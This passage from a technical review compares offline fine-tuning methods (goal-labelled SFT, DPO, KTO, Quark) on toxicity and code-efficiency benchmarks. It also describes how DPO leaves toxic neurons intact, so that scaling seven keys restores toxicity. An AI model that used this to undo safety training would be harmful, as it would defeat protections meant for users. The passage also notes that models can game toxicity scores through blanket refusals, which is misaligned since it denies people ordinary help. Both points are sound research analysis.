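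Brandfonbrener and colleagues also tested conditioning on simulated movement tasks. It did well when trained on 25 good but not optimal human demonstrations of handling a pen. In another task, a point had to reach a goal region surrounded by a ring with negative rewards, and the data came from a random walk. Most walks that reached the goal spent more time in the ring than in the goal region, so very few had a positive total reward. Agents conditioned on high rewards didn't even learn to achieve positive ones. Conditioning on a high score can't replace good examples when the data contain almost none.

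Li and colleagues compare threshold goals with SFT, but not with the average score of the responses that the model imitated. For code, a rough comparison is possible. If the highest threshold was about 0.82, as in the example instruction, the top fifth of programs had an average Beyond Score between 0.82 and 1. The trained model averaged 0.714 on the test tasks, with failed programs counted as zero. Its passing programs averaged about 0.92 (0.714 divided by the pass rate of 0.777). The model therefore scored below its examples overall, though its passing programs could be slightly more or less efficient than those examples. The test tasks also differ from the training tasks. The results support the claim that threshold goals do better than filtering, but they don't establish that the model exceeds the average score of the examples it imitated.

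### A control without goals

Training with threshold goals repeats the best responses, which could improve the model even if the labels had no effect. To test this, Li and colleagues repeated the data in a similar way and ran plain SFT without goals (see the section on SFT). This control had a Beyond Score of 0.598, compared with 0.676 for token goals and 0.714 for written goals. The standard deviations are between 0.010 and 0.017, so the labels clearly improve the score on code.

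The evidence from toxicity is weaker. Li and colleagues generated five answers to each test prompt, took the highest toxicity score among the five, and averaged it over the prompts. The control scored 0.132, token goals 0.125 and written goals 0.115, where lower is better. The gain from token goals is no larger than the control's standard deviation of 0.007.

The control doesn't match the goal-labelled data exactly. As Li and colleagues describe it, the control would repeat each of A's answers five times and the answers scoring 0.85 and 0.80 four times each, while the filtered threshold rows contain each of A's answers twice as often as each of the other two. The average scores are close, at 0.881 for the control and 0.892 for the filtered rows. More importantly, the control imitates the top two bins together, while the developer asks the goal-conditioned model for the top bin alone. SFT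 on the top fifth would be a closer match. Since written threshold goals beat SFT at every cutoff that Li and colleagues tried, this difference probably doesn't account for the whole gain.

### The goal filter

The filter turns out to be essential. This table compares threshold goals with and without it, and includes interval goals for reference:

| Goals | Average highest toxicity | Pass rate on code | Beyond Score |
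|---|---|---|---|
| Interval, tokens | 0.134 | 0.718 | 0.650 |
| Threshold, tokens, no filter | 0.173 | 0.694 | 0.634 |
| Threshold, tokens, filter | 0.125 | 0.764 | 0.676 |
| Interval, written | 0.129 | 0.731 | 0.662 |
| Threshold, written, no filter | 0.156 | 0.743 | 0.658 |
| Threshold, written, filter | 0.115 | 0.777 | 0.714 |

Without the filter, threshold goals did worse on toxicity than both interval goals and SFT on the top 25%, which scored 0.139. They did no better than interval goals on the Beyond Score. Since Li and colleagues describe the filter only for threshold goals, their comparison with interval goals changes both the type of goal and the filtering. They don't report a model trained on interval goals with the lower bins removed. Much of the gain they credit to thresholds could therefore come from the filter. Consistent with this, Lu and colleagues found that training on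 Quark's top bin alone lowered toxicity further.

Unfiltered thresholds may do badly for two reasons, both visible in the invented log. With unfiltered thresholds, only 2 of the 30 rows have the highest goal, compared with 2 of 10 for interval goals and 2 of 6 after filtering. The goals are also harder to tell apart, because the same good answers appear under all of them. The average score rises from 0.635 for the lowest goal to 0.925 for the highest with unfiltered thresholds, but from 0.25 to 0.925 with intervals.

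Li and colleagues also tried dropping goals below the 25th and 75th percentiles, and found the median generally robust. A higher cutoff leaves fewer goals and fewer examples. With five equal bins, the 75% cutoff should leave only the highest threshold, so every row has the same goal. Training is then SFT on the top fifth of the log with a fixed instruction in the prompt. Li and colleagues report that the written version still beat both SFT and the strongest competing method on each task at this setting. If so, a model can beat these baselines without learning any relationship between thresholds, and the written instruction may account for much of the improvement.

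### What the written instruction adds

Replacing tokens with words helped threshold goals more than interval goals. On code, it raised the Beyond Score by 0.038 with thresholds and 0.012 with intervals. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gains were 0.057 and 0.013. For a model that already follows instructions, a request for a score above 0.82 may be more natural than a request for a score between two limits.

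The exact wording seems to matter less. Li and colleagues shortened the instructions to the name of the measure and the threshold, leaving out the explanation of the scale. The Beyond Score fell from 0.714 to 0.703, and the average highest toxicity rose from 0.115 to 0.119. Both changes are about as large as the variation between seeds. The short version still did better than tokens on both tasks. A further test could replace the number with a general request for efficient code, to show whether the threshold itself contributes anything.

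#### The missing baseline

Li and colleagues don't compare against the untuned model with only the written instruction in its prompt. Their base model already follows instructions, so the instruction alone might lead it to write less toxic text or faster code. The comparison with SFT also doesn't show how the SFT model would do with the same instruction. Some of the advantage of written goals could therefore come from a better prompt, which requires no fine-tuning.

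On code, the meaning of the plain-language instruction could explain only part of the 0.116 gain in Beyond Score over the control without goals, because goal tokens that had no meaning before fine-tuning account for 0.078 of it. On toxicity, token goals account for only 0.007 of the 0.017 reduction, so the instruction's meaning could explain a larger share.

Earlier work on code suggests that an instruction alone is often not enough. In *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits*, Shypula, Madaan and colleagues (2023) asked models that had not been fine-tuned for the task to make correct C++ programs faster. With one attempt per program, CodeLlama 13B produced a correct version at least 10% faster for 0.4% of the programs, GPT-3.5 for 16.3% and GPT-4 for 8.5%. The CodeLlama models had no instruction tuning, so their results are weak evidence about Qwen. *Multi-level Code Optimization via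 Mixture of Prompts* (2026) reports that simple prompting methods, such as giving examples or asking for step-by-step reasoning, sped up far fewer programs when GPT-4o had written the original than when a person had. Both papers study rewriting existing programs, which is a different task from writing efficient code from scratch.

The need for training is less clear for toxicity, because a model may be able to avoid offensive language when asked, whereas it can't write a faster algorithm that it doesn't know. A developer should test the untuned model with the instruction to avoid offensive language before doing any training, and give the same instruction to the SFT model.

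#### Independent evidence for written labels

Shypula and colleagues also fine-tuned models with written quality labels, three years before the study by Li and colleagues. Their data consisted of about 78,000 pairs of slow and fast programs by human programmers. The prompt for each pair asked the model to optimise the slow program to a score out of 10, where 10 meant that the fast program was in the top 10% of solutions to that task. At test time, every prompt requested 10 out of 10. They compared this with training on all pairs without labels and on 4,085 pairs with the largest speed-ups. These are the results for CodeLlama 13B:

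| Training data | Speed-up, one attempt | Correct, one attempt | Speed-up, best of eight | Correct, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, no labels | 1.52× | 55.4% | 2.71× | 75.5% |
| Best pairs only | 1.43× | 70.6% | 3.43× | 85.1% |
| All pairs, written labels | 2.95× | 38.6% | 5.65× | 71.0% |

With one attempt, the labelled model's average speed-up was about twice that of the other two, even though wrong or slower programs counted as no speed-up. The labels were intervals, and Shypula and colleagues kept all the data, so their result is evidence for written labels but not for thresholds or the goal filter. It also fits poorly with the filter ablation, because here the weaker examples did not reduce the speed-up.

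With one attempt, the model trained with written labels produced correct programs only 38.6% of the time, compared with 70.6% for the model trained on the best pairs. Every program in the training data was correct, so the label described only speed, and the model apparently took more risks with its programs to make them fast. The Beyond Score gives failed programs zero, so a high threshold requires correctness as well. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the pass rate rose along with efficiency. The score used in a quality goal should therefore cover everything the answer needs to get right.

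### Number of bins and exact scores

Li and colleagues found that more bins generally improved results until the top bin had too few examples. In the invented log, two bins would give a top threshold of 0.70 and top-bin examples averaging 0.84. Five bins would raise that average to 0.925, and ten would raise it to 0.95 but leave only one example in the top bin. With the median filter, two bins would leave one goal, five would leave two and ten would leave five, so with ten bins the best response would appear five times. Comparing bin counts therefore combines the effects of a better top bin, more goals and more repetition. Li and colleagues used five bins in all their main experiments, but a developer with a much larger log could probably use more.

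Exact scores failed as labels on toxicity, as they did on code in the previous section. The average highest toxicity score rose from 0.134 to 0.179 when an extra layer supplied the exact score, and from 0.129 to 0.168 when the prompt included it as a number. Both results are worse than SFT on the top 25%.

These tests asked for an exact score, however, not a minimum. Li and colleagues blame the failure on a shortage of examples, which needn't affect thresholds. In the invented log, no response scored exactly 0.50, but seven scored at least that much. A developer could train on many different numbers without using bins by choosing a different threshold for each row, as Schmidhuber proposed with fractions of the reward. Li and colleagues didn't test this.

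### Requests above the highest threshold

A written goal can include a number that never appeared in training, whereas a token goal is limited to the tokens the model has learned. Li and colleagues multiplied the highest threshold by factors from 1.04 to 1.24 and used the results as goals at test time. At these two extremes, a threshold of 0.80 becomes 0.83 and 0.99. As the factor increased, performance improved slightly and then declined, but it generally stayed above most of the baselines.

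The improvement is the most direct evidence that the model can use a goal beyond those it trained on, but it was small. Part of the later decline may come from setting thresholds that are impossible to reach. If the highest threshold for code was 0.82, multiplying it by 1.24 would give an efficiency score of 1.02, above the maximum of 1. Trying a slightly higher threshold requires no further training, so a developer can compare a few values on held-out prompts and keep the original if none helps.

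## Testing the methods on toxic text

Toxicity is a convenient test for offline fine-tuning because software can score any text for it, so a developer can label a large log and grade the trained model without human raters. Li and colleagues used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 100,000 prompts for testing whether models produce toxic text. Many look harmless, such as "I cant believe the people of...", but language models often continue them offensively.

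### Three measures

In the test by Li and colleagues, the model writes five responses to each prompt, and Perspective API scores each response's toxicity from 0 to 1. The service defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion.

Average maximum toxicity, already used in the previous section, is the highest score among each prompt's five responses, averaged over all prompts. The toxic share is the proportion of prompts with at least one response scoring above 0.5. If the worst responses to three prompts score 0.62, 0.20 and 0.08, the average maximum is 0.30 and the toxic share is one third. Both measures use the worst response because even one toxic response in five can cause offence.

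Both also depend on the number of responses per prompt. Suppose 3.2% of prompts get at least one toxic response in five attempts. If every prompt carried the same risk, 25 attempts would raise the share to 15%. The increase would be smaller in practice because the risk is concentrated in certain prompts, but results from different numbers of attempts still aren't comparable.

The third measure, perplexity, is a check on fluency. It is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities. For two tokens with probabilities of 0.44 and 0.77, it is about 1.7. Li and colleagues calculated it under the untuned model, so a high value means the fine-tuned model writes text that the untuned model would have been unlikely to produce.

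### Quark's results on GPT-2

Lu and colleagues used the same prompts in 2022 to test Quark, their online method. They trained GPT-2 Large on 85,000 prompts, then generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 non-toxic test prompts. These are some of their results, with perplexity under the larger GPT-2 XL:

| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Toxic share | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, untuned | 0.527 | 52.0% | 11.31 |
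| DAPT | 0.428 | 36.0% | 31.21 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 12.8% | 32.41 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 4.4% | 14.27 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 3.5% | 12.47 |

DAPT continues training on non-toxic text, which makes it the closest of these to filtered SFT. DExperts leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts its token probabilities using two other models, one trained on non-toxic text and one on toxic text. Quark had the lowest toxicity, and its perplexity stayed close to the original model's. It also cut the toxic share from 61.0% to 1.8% on prompts from a different source, a creative writing collection.

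Human raters saw smaller differences. On RealToxicityPrompts, they judged Quark's text less toxic than GPT-2's in 21% of comparisons and more toxic in 7%. Quark and DAPT tied, with each judged less toxic in 12% of comparisons, even though DAPT's average maximum toxicity was more than twice as high. Quark and PPO also tied at 12%. Raters may have seen smaller differences partly because the automatic measures depend on the worst of 25 texts, while a rater usually sees an ordinary one. On the creative-writing prompts, the raters favoured Quark over both DAPT (16% to 10%) and PPO (15% to 8%).

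### Results for the offline methods

Li and colleagues' results for Qwen3-4B are below. The fourth column converts the toxic share into a number of prompts out of 5,000.

| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Toxic share | Prompts out of 5,000 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 0.152 | 4.2% | 210 | 61.4 |
| SFT on the top 25% | 0.139 | 3.2% | 160 | 59.4 |
| Interval goals, tokens | 0.134 | 2.7% | 135 | 55.1 |
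| Interval goals, written | 0.129 | 2.7% | 135 | 58.7 |
| Threshold goals, tokens | 0.125 | 2.5% | 125 | 54.0 |
| Threshold goals, written | 0.115 | 1.9% | 95 | 58.3 |

PPLM uses a toxicity classifier to steer the model during generation, without changing the model's weights. With DExperts, 3.9% of the output was toxic. With LLMEraser, a fine-tuning method for removing unwanted behaviour, the share was 2.5%, the same as with token thresholds.

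Written threshold goals left 65 fewer prompts with a toxic response than SFT did, a reduction of about 41%. The standard deviation between training runs corresponds to 5 prompts for SFT and 15 for written thresholds, so the difference is unlikely to be noise. The difference between token thresholds and plain SFT on repeated good responses, the control from the previous section, is less certain. The control had a toxic share of 2.9% with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, and the 2.5% for token thresholds is within that range.

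The average maximum fell by 0.024 between SFT and written thresholds. If the worst responses to those 65 prompts had dropped from 0.7 to 0.1, this would account for only about 0.008 of that. Most of the fall therefore probably comes from responses that were already below the 0.5 cutoff, where a lower score may make no difference to a reader. The toxic share is closer to what a developer cares about, though it depends on relatively few prompts.

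Perplexity was 58.3 with written thresholds, slightly better than SFT's 59.4, so there is no sign from this measure that they lowered toxicity by damaging the text. Token thresholds stayed closest to the original model, so there may be a small trade-off between the two kinds of label.

#### DPO and KTO on Llama

The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct include two preference methods:

| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Toxic share | Prompts out of 5,000 |
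|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.119 | 2.1% | 105 |
| KTO | 0.117 | 1.5% | 75 |
| SFT on the top 25% | 0.113 | 1.7% | 85 |
| Interval goals, tokens | 0.112 | 1.6% | 80 |
| Interval goals, written | 0.109 | 1.5% | 75 |
| Threshold goals, tokens | 0.107 | 1.3% | 65 |
| Threshold goals, written | 0.104 | 1.0% | 50 |

The goal-conditioned methods ranked in the same order on Llama as on Qwen, and written thresholds again had the lowest toxicity. The differences in the average maximum were smaller, with only 0.009 between SFT and written thresholds. Plain SFT on Llama also had a lower average maximum than the best method on Qwen, so the choice of starting model can matter as much as the choice of training method.

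DPO did worse than SFT on both measures, even though building its pairs required scoring five responses per prompt. The way the pairs were chosen may explain this. Li and colleagues kept the pair with the widest gap in scores for each prompt, but for some prompts all five responses were probably harmless, so even the widest gap would have been small. DPO would then penalise an acceptable response as strongly as an abusive one. An offset like the one Amini and colleagues tested on toxicity would reduce that penalty, but this comparison doesn't include one.

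KTO had a similar problem with its labels. Li and colleagues used the same top-25% cutoff as for SFT, which marks 21,250 of the 85,000 responses as good and the other 63,750 as bad, though many of the responses marked bad were probably harmless. A cutoff at the point where responses become unacceptable would make more sense for toxicity. KTO still had a lower toxic share than SFT, but the gap is no larger than the variation between runs.

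#### How toxic was the untuned model?

Neither table includes the untuned model, so the tables rank the methods but don't show how much any of them reduced toxicity. The goal instructions give a rough idea of how toxic the untuned model was. In Li and colleagues' example, the goal is a non-toxicity score above 0.80. If this was the highest of the five thresholds for Qwen, about four fifths of the untuned model's training responses had toxicity scores of 0.20 or more, and the average score was at least 0.16. On average, a single response from the untuned model would then have been more toxic than the most toxic of five responses after SFT. But the 0.80 may be only an illustration, and the training prompts may have been more provocative than the test prompts.

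### What DPO changes inside a model

A lower toxicity score could mean that the model has lost the ability to write toxic text, or that it still can but does so less often. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, investigated this by comparing the internals of GPT-2 Medium before and after DPO.

A transformer such as GPT-2 represents the text so far as a vector and updates it layer by layer. Part of each layer is a block of neurons, 4,096 in this model. Each neuron $i$ has a key vector $k_i$, which determines when it is active, and a value vector $v_i$, which it adds to the running vector $x$. The block's total contribution is

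$$\sum_i \mathrm{GELU}(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i.$$

The GELU function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns most negative ones into negative numbers near zero. Adding a value vector makes some tokens more likely and others less likely.

To find the neurons that promote toxic language, Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's internal vectors for 561,808 online comments that people had labelled toxic or non-toxic. The classifier labelled 94% of held-out comments correctly, and its weights gave a direction for toxicity. They then looked for value vectors that pointed in a similar direction. The ones they list mostly promoted insults and obscenities. Subtracting one of them from the model's final layer reduced average toxicity from 0.453 to 0.305 on 1,199 especially provocative prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, so these vectors affect what the model writes.

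The DPO dataset contained 24,576 pairs built from sentences in Wikipedia articles. GPT-2 generated the preferred continuation in each pair normally and the rejected one while PPLM steered it towards toxicity. Training needed only about 6,000 pairs and lowered average toxicity to 0.208. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose slightly, from 21.7 to 23.3.

#### Bypassed, but still there

DPO barely changed the model's weights, including the toxic value vectors. Each set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. However, the toxic neurons were much less active, because the vectors reaching them had shifted away from the neurons' keys.

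This shift came from tiny changes to many neurons in earlier layers. Most neurons are inactive for any given text, and GELU gives an inactive neuron a small negative activation. DPO had moved many of the value vectors slightly in the direction opposite to the shift. Multiplying them by negative activations reversed that direction, and the small contributions added up to the shift.

Lee and colleagues could undo the effect by multiplying the keys of seven toxic neurons by ten. Average toxicity rose to 0.458, about the same as before DPO, and perplexity hardly changed. An invented example shows why this can work. Suppose that for some text, the product $x \cdot k_i$ for a toxic neuron was 2.0 before DPO and 0.2 afterwards. Its activation falls from 1.95 to 0.12. Multiplying the key by ten brings the product back to 2.0 and the activation back to 1.95. The edit would not reactivate the neuron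 if DPO had made the product negative, so its success suggests that DPO often left these neurons weakly active.

The experiment shows that a model with a good toxicity score can still be capable of writing toxic text. It is weaker evidence that DPO works entirely by turning down these neurons. Multiplying the same keys by ten in the original GPT-2 would be a useful control, because amplifying toxic neurons might raise toxicity in any model. Short training may also partly explain why the changes are small.

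Lee and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty behind DPO keeps the changes small and spread out. Li and colleagues also added a KL penalty to their toxicity training, so their goal-conditioned models may likewise avoid toxic text without losing the ability to write it. Developers should also test any of these models on prompts from people deliberately trying to get toxic text.

### One classifier for training and testing

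Li and colleagues used Perspective API both to label their training data and to grade the results. If the classifier rates a harmless phrase as toxic, training teaches the model to avoid the phrase, and avoiding it improves the model's test score. Training can also reinforce abuse that the classifier misses, and the test won't detect it. Lu and colleagues note that Perspective API is imperfect and reflects some social biases.

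This weakness may also affect the ranking of the methods. Methods that use more of the information in the scores can learn more about both toxicity and the classifier's mistakes. Part of goal-conditioned training's lead over SFT could therefore come from fitting Perspective API's mistakes more closely. The ties in Lu and colleagues' human comparisons show that people can find it hard to see a large difference in Perspective API scores. Li and colleagues' toxicity results all come from automatic scoring, so a human comparison between SFT and written thresholds would be especially useful.

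The scores can also change over time, because Google, which runs the service, can update the classifier. Lu and colleagues collected their scores between January and May 2022 and warn that they reflect the version available then. They took the results for GPT-2, DAPT and DExperts from a paper published in 2021, so their table may combine scores from different versions. The comparison between Quark and PPO is more reliable because they ran it themselves.

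#### Bland and evasive answers

A model can also get a low toxicity score by saying very little. If it answered every prompt, including harmless ones, with "I'd rather not continue this text", its toxicity score would be near zero. Perplexity may not reveal the problem, because a model that already follows instructions assigns a high probability to a stock refusal. A model that refused everything could therefore do well on all three of Li and colleagues' measures.

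Lu and colleagues also measured the variety of word sequences and asked people which text was more relevant to the prompt. Quark's text was slightly less varied than GPT-2's, but raters found it more relevant in 22% of comparisons and less relevant in 14%, so its low toxicity doesn't seem to come from evasion. *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses* (Lu, 2025) also considers over-alignment and possible damage to language ability as side effects of safety training. For a chat model, a developer could count refusals on harmless prompts and have people rate a sample of answers for relevance.

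### Repeating the tests after 2026

These tests will soon be impossible to repeat exactly because Perspective API is closing. According to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will remain active until 31 December 2026, and users will get no direct help moving to a replacement. The plan was to handle requests for access and higher usage limits only until February 2026.

The prompts and any scores that researchers have saved will still be available. An offline method can continue to train on a saved log, whereas Quark or PPO would need a new classifier to score the responses generated during training. But nobody will be able to score a new model's responses in the same way, so if a future method gets an average maximum of 0.10 from a different classifier, that won't show whether it is better than the method with written thresholds, which got 0.115.

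Researchers can still make fair comparisons if they have kept the old models' responses, because a new classifier can score old and new responses together. An openly available classifier with a fixed version would also avoid unannounced updates. Training a substitute on saved Perspective API scores would keep the new scale close to the old one, but it would also copy the old classifier's mistakes. A developer with a log of these scores could train a language model on them and test it with an independent classifier, to see whether the improvement depends on the classifier that produced the labels.

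## Testing the methods on correct and efficient code

Software can grade code more finely than it can grade most kinds of writing. Running a program on test cases shows whether it works, and timing the run shows how efficient it is. *Mercury* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2024) compares two model-written programs for sorting a list of numbers. Both pass all 100 test cases, so they would get the same pass-or-fail label, but one takes 5,714 milliseconds and the other 121.

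### Mercury and the Beyond Score

Du and colleagues built the Mercury benchmark from problems on LeetCode, a website for practising programming. It has 1,889 Python tasks, 1,633 for training and 256 for testing. Each test task comes with a program that generates test cases and an average of 18.4 different solutions that people had submitted to the site. GPT-4 drafted the generators, and the researchers corrected any whose cases failed LeetCode's own checks. Mercury is still in use, for example in the *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (2026).

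Running times depend on the task and the computer, so the Beyond Score compares each program with the human solutions to the same task, run in the same environment. If $R$ is the set of their running times and $r$ is the new program's time, the program scores

$$p = \frac{\max(R) - \mathrm{clip}(r, \min(R), \max(R))}{\max(R) - \min(R)}.$$

The clip function replaces a time outside the human range with the nearest end of that range. A program that fails any test counts as infinitely slow and scores zero. The Beyond Score is the average of $p$ over all tasks and attempts.

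Suppose a task has five human solutions, which take 100, 120, 150, 200 and 900 milliseconds. A new program that takes 300 milliseconds scores (900 − 300) / (900 − 100) = 0.75. A program that takes 80 milliseconds scores 1, and one that takes 900 milliseconds scores 0, the same as a failing program. Because a passing program scores at most 1 and a failing one scores 0, the Beyond Score cannot exceed the pass rate on the same programs.

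Du and colleagues describe the score as a percentile, but the program with a score of 0.75 is slower than four of the five human solutions. The score matches a percentile only if running times are spread evenly between the fastest and the slowest, and the researchers list this assumption as a limitation. One very slow solution raises the scores of the others. The four faster solutions all score at least 0.875 and so meet the goal of "greater than 0.82" from the section on threshold goals. Without the 900-millisecond solution, only the fastest would. A single cutoff for the whole log may therefore select many mediocre programs for some tasks and very few programs for others.

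### Results on Qwen3-4B

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 20,000 Mercury solutions, with the Beyond Score as feedback. For DPO, they used the five pairs per task with the largest differences in running time, as Du and colleagues did. The last column of this table is the Beyond Score divided by the pass rate, which is the average score of the programs that passed if both measures cover the same programs.

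| Method | Pass rate | Beyond Score | Average score of passing programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.675 | 0.498 | 0.74 |
| KTO | 0.685 | 0.512 | 0.75 |
| SimPO | 0.698 | 0.534 | 0.77 |
| SFT on the top 25% | 0.723 | 0.563 | 0.78 |
| AlphaDPO | 0.710 | 0.592 | 0.83 |
| Weighted SFT | 0.734 | 0.602 | 0.82 |
| Interval goals, tokens | 0.718 | 0.650 | 0.91 |
| Interval goals, written | 0.731 | 0.662 | 0.91 |
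| Threshold goals, tokens | 0.764 | 0.676 | 0.88 |
| Threshold goals, written | 0.777 | 0.714 | 0.92 |

Interval goals with tokens had almost the same pass rate as SFT, so their higher Beyond Score came from faster programs. Written threshold goals improved both speed and correctness. If the SFT model had passed as often as the written-threshold model but its programs had been no faster, its Beyond Score would have been about 0.605. By this estimate, correctness accounts for 0.042 of the 0.151 difference between the two models' scores, and speed for the other 0.109.

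We would expect the improvement in speed if graded labels help a model distinguish fast programs from merely acceptable ones. The improvement in correctness is harder to explain. A program must work to get a high Beyond Score, but Du and colleagues tested all of Mercury's solutions, so the training data contained no broken programs to give low labels. The written instruction asks for "a correct Python solution", which may help, but the token version also had a higher pass rate than SFT. Repeating the best programs without goals barely raised the pass rate (0.727). The pass rates of SFT and written thresholds differ by about 14 of the 256 test tasks, so the choice of tasks could explain some of the difference.

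The weighted method in the table is iw-SFT, which Li and colleagues identify as the strongest competing method on code. Its weights don't depend on the scores, so its result doesn't show how well SFT would do if each program's weight reflected its Beyond Score.

One version of the paper also breaks down these results by difficulty, but the figures are inconsistent. For easy tasks, it gives written threshold goals a pass rate of 0.845 and a Beyond Score of 0.956, which is impossible if both describe the same programs. SFT's Beyond Scores, weighted by the number of test tasks at each difficulty, average 0.606, but the reported overall score is 0.563. The overall scores are safer to use because they all stay below the pass rates, but the mismatch is a reason to want an independent replication. These inconsistencies also weaken Li and colleagues' claim that written thresholds help most on difficult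 tasks.

### Results on Llama-3.1-8B

Interval goals did not improve on SFT when Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Method | Pass rate | Beyond Score |
|---|---|---|
| Interval goals, tokens | 0.629 | 0.501 |
| DPO | 0.630 | 0.507 |
| Interval goals, written | 0.634 | 0.514 |
| SFT on the top 25% | 0.635 | 0.515 |
| KTO | 0.639 | 0.521 |
| Threshold goals, tokens | 0.662 | 0.553 |
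| Threshold goals, written | 0.694 | 0.610 |

The first five methods are within 0.02 of each other on the Beyond Score. Passing programs averaged about 0.80 for the model with interval tokens and about 0.81 for SFT, so the large gain in speed on Qwen did not recur here. Threshold goals still had a clear advantage, and written thresholds scored 0.095 higher than SFT.

It is unclear why interval goals helped one model and not the other. The Llama model is twice as large but solved fewer tasks after every kind of training. A model may need to be fairly good at a task before it can use labels for small differences in speed, but two models are too few to test this.

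### Why DPO fell below SFT

DPO's low score on Qwen may partly come from its training pairs. In four of the five pairs with the largest time differences in the example above, the 900-millisecond program loses to a faster one. The fifth pair compares the 100- and 200-millisecond programs. The model therefore mostly learns from these pairs to avoid one very slow program, and learns little about which of the faster programs is best.

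Every rejected program is correct, so making these programs less likely could make working code less likely in general, and the loss doesn't penalise that. KTO has a similar problem, as it did for toxicity, because its cutoff marks 15,000 programs as bad even though they all pass their tests.

Likelihood displacement could make this worse. In *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025) trained small code models on 2,500 pairs for correctness and another 2,500 for efficiency. Every 100 updates, they measured the models' probabilities for 500 of the preferred programs, the rejected ones and some alternatives. SFT made the preferred programs more likely, but DPO made both programs in each pair less likely, even when it followed SFT. The probability moved to whatever output was already most likely.

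They illustrate the risk with three possible programs that have starting probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The only training pair prefers the first program to the second. A model that gives the three programs probabilities of 0.2, 0 and 0.8 has a DPO loss of zero, even though the preferred program has become less likely. If the third program is broken, the model now fails 80% of the time. If the third program is correct and faster than the other two, the model has improved on its training data.

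Yin and colleagues therefore expect SFT to be enough for properties such as correctness, where a test can confirm that an answer is as good as possible. For efficiency, where a faster program might exist that nobody has found, they expect SFT followed by DPO to do better. Their experiments on six tasks supported these expectations. They also propose a loss that moves gradually from SFT to DPO as the model becomes more confident in its output. This loss matched or beat both approaches.

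### The opposite result on the same benchmark

Du and colleagues had already compared SFT and DPO on Mercury, and DPO had the higher Beyond Score for nine of ten models. These are the results for six of them, on the same 0-to-1 scale:

| Model | Pass rate, untuned | Pass rate, SFT | Pass rate, DPO | Beyond, untuned | Beyond, SFT | Beyond, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 3B | 0.378 | 0.388 | 0.411 | 0.334 | 0.340 | 0.324 |
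| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 0.610 | 0.622 | 0.654 | 0.483 | 0.494 | 0.497 |
| CodeQwen1.5 7B | 0.611 | 0.619 | 0.611 | 0.478 | 0.478 | 0.485 |
| StarCoder2 15B | 0.580 | 0.613 | 0.667 | 0.492 | 0.479 | 0.590 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 0.650 | 0.587 | 0.734 | 0.485 | 0.383 | 0.665 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 0.524 | 0.475 | 0.706 | 0.424 | 0.369 | 0.639 |

SFT lowered the Beyond Score of seven of the ten models, including the three largest. On the 33-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, it more than doubled the number of programs that ran but gave a wrong answer, from 119 to 276 out of 1,280. Du and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning for speed erased some of what the larger models had learned earlier.

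This result matters for the comparison by Li and colleagues because their code tables, like their toxicity tables, leave out the untuned model. The SFT score of 0.563 on Qwen could therefore be an improvement or a decline. If it is a decline, part of the advantage of goal labels could come from damaging the model less than SFT does.

The two studies disagree less than they first appear to. In the Mercury paper, DPO's large advantages are mostly on models with 13 billion parameters or more, while Li and colleagues used models with 4 and 8 billion. In the table above, the three smallest models had similar Beyond Scores after SFT and DPO. On Llama-3.1-8B, DPO was only 0.008 below SFT, which is close to the variation between training runs. The main disagreement is therefore the gap of 0.065 on Qwen3-4B.

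The training procedures also differed. Du and colleagues first trained the DPO reference model to write the faster solutions, so it already wrote code similar to the preferred programs when DPO began. If Li and colleagues applied DPO directly to Qwen3-4B, displacement was a greater risk, because people wrote the preferred programs, which may have differed from the model's own code. Running DPO on Li and colleagues' SFT model would test this explanation.

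The Mercury comparison also gave DPO some advantages. SFT ran for 200 steps on the fastest solution to each task, while DPO ran for 500 steps on up to five pairs per task. The base models often produced malformed code, such as programs with bad indentation or missing endings, and DPO reduced these errors. On the DeepSeek 33B model, they fell from 234 to 146, a drop larger than the increase in passing programs. An instruction-tuned model like Qwen3-4B probably makes fewer such errors, so DPO would have less to fix. But DPO also made the DeepSeek model's working programs faster, raising their average score from about 0.72 to 0.92.

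### Pairs of working and broken programs

A developer could instead use DPO to teach correctness, with a working program as the preferred response and a broken one as the rejected response. Sivapiran and Uddin (2026) tested this in *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM* on five models, each in a pretrained and an instruction-tuned version. Each model wrote several programs per instruction, and the researchers paired one that passed its tests with one that failed. This gave about 33,000 to 70,000 pairs per model. They trained the models with SFT on the working programs, then with DPO on the pairs.

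These results are for the instruction-tuned versions. HumanEval measures correctness on 164 short Python problems, and EvalPerf measures efficiency against reference solutions on 118 tasks.

| Model | HumanEval, before | HumanEval, SFT | HumanEval, SFT then DPO | EvalPerf, before | EvalPerf, SFT | EvalPerf, SFT then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 85.4% | 86.0% | 85.4% | 71.1% | 72.6% | 73.3% |
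| Llama 3 8B | 61.0% | 57.9% | 56.1% | 57.4% | 53.6% | 56.4% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 39.0% | 40.9% | 37.2% | 43.7% | 45.3% | 47.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 66.5% | 62.2% | 66.5% | 56.5% | 57.0% | 57.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 72.0% | 73.8% | 73.2% | 72.7% | 72.8% | 73.6% |

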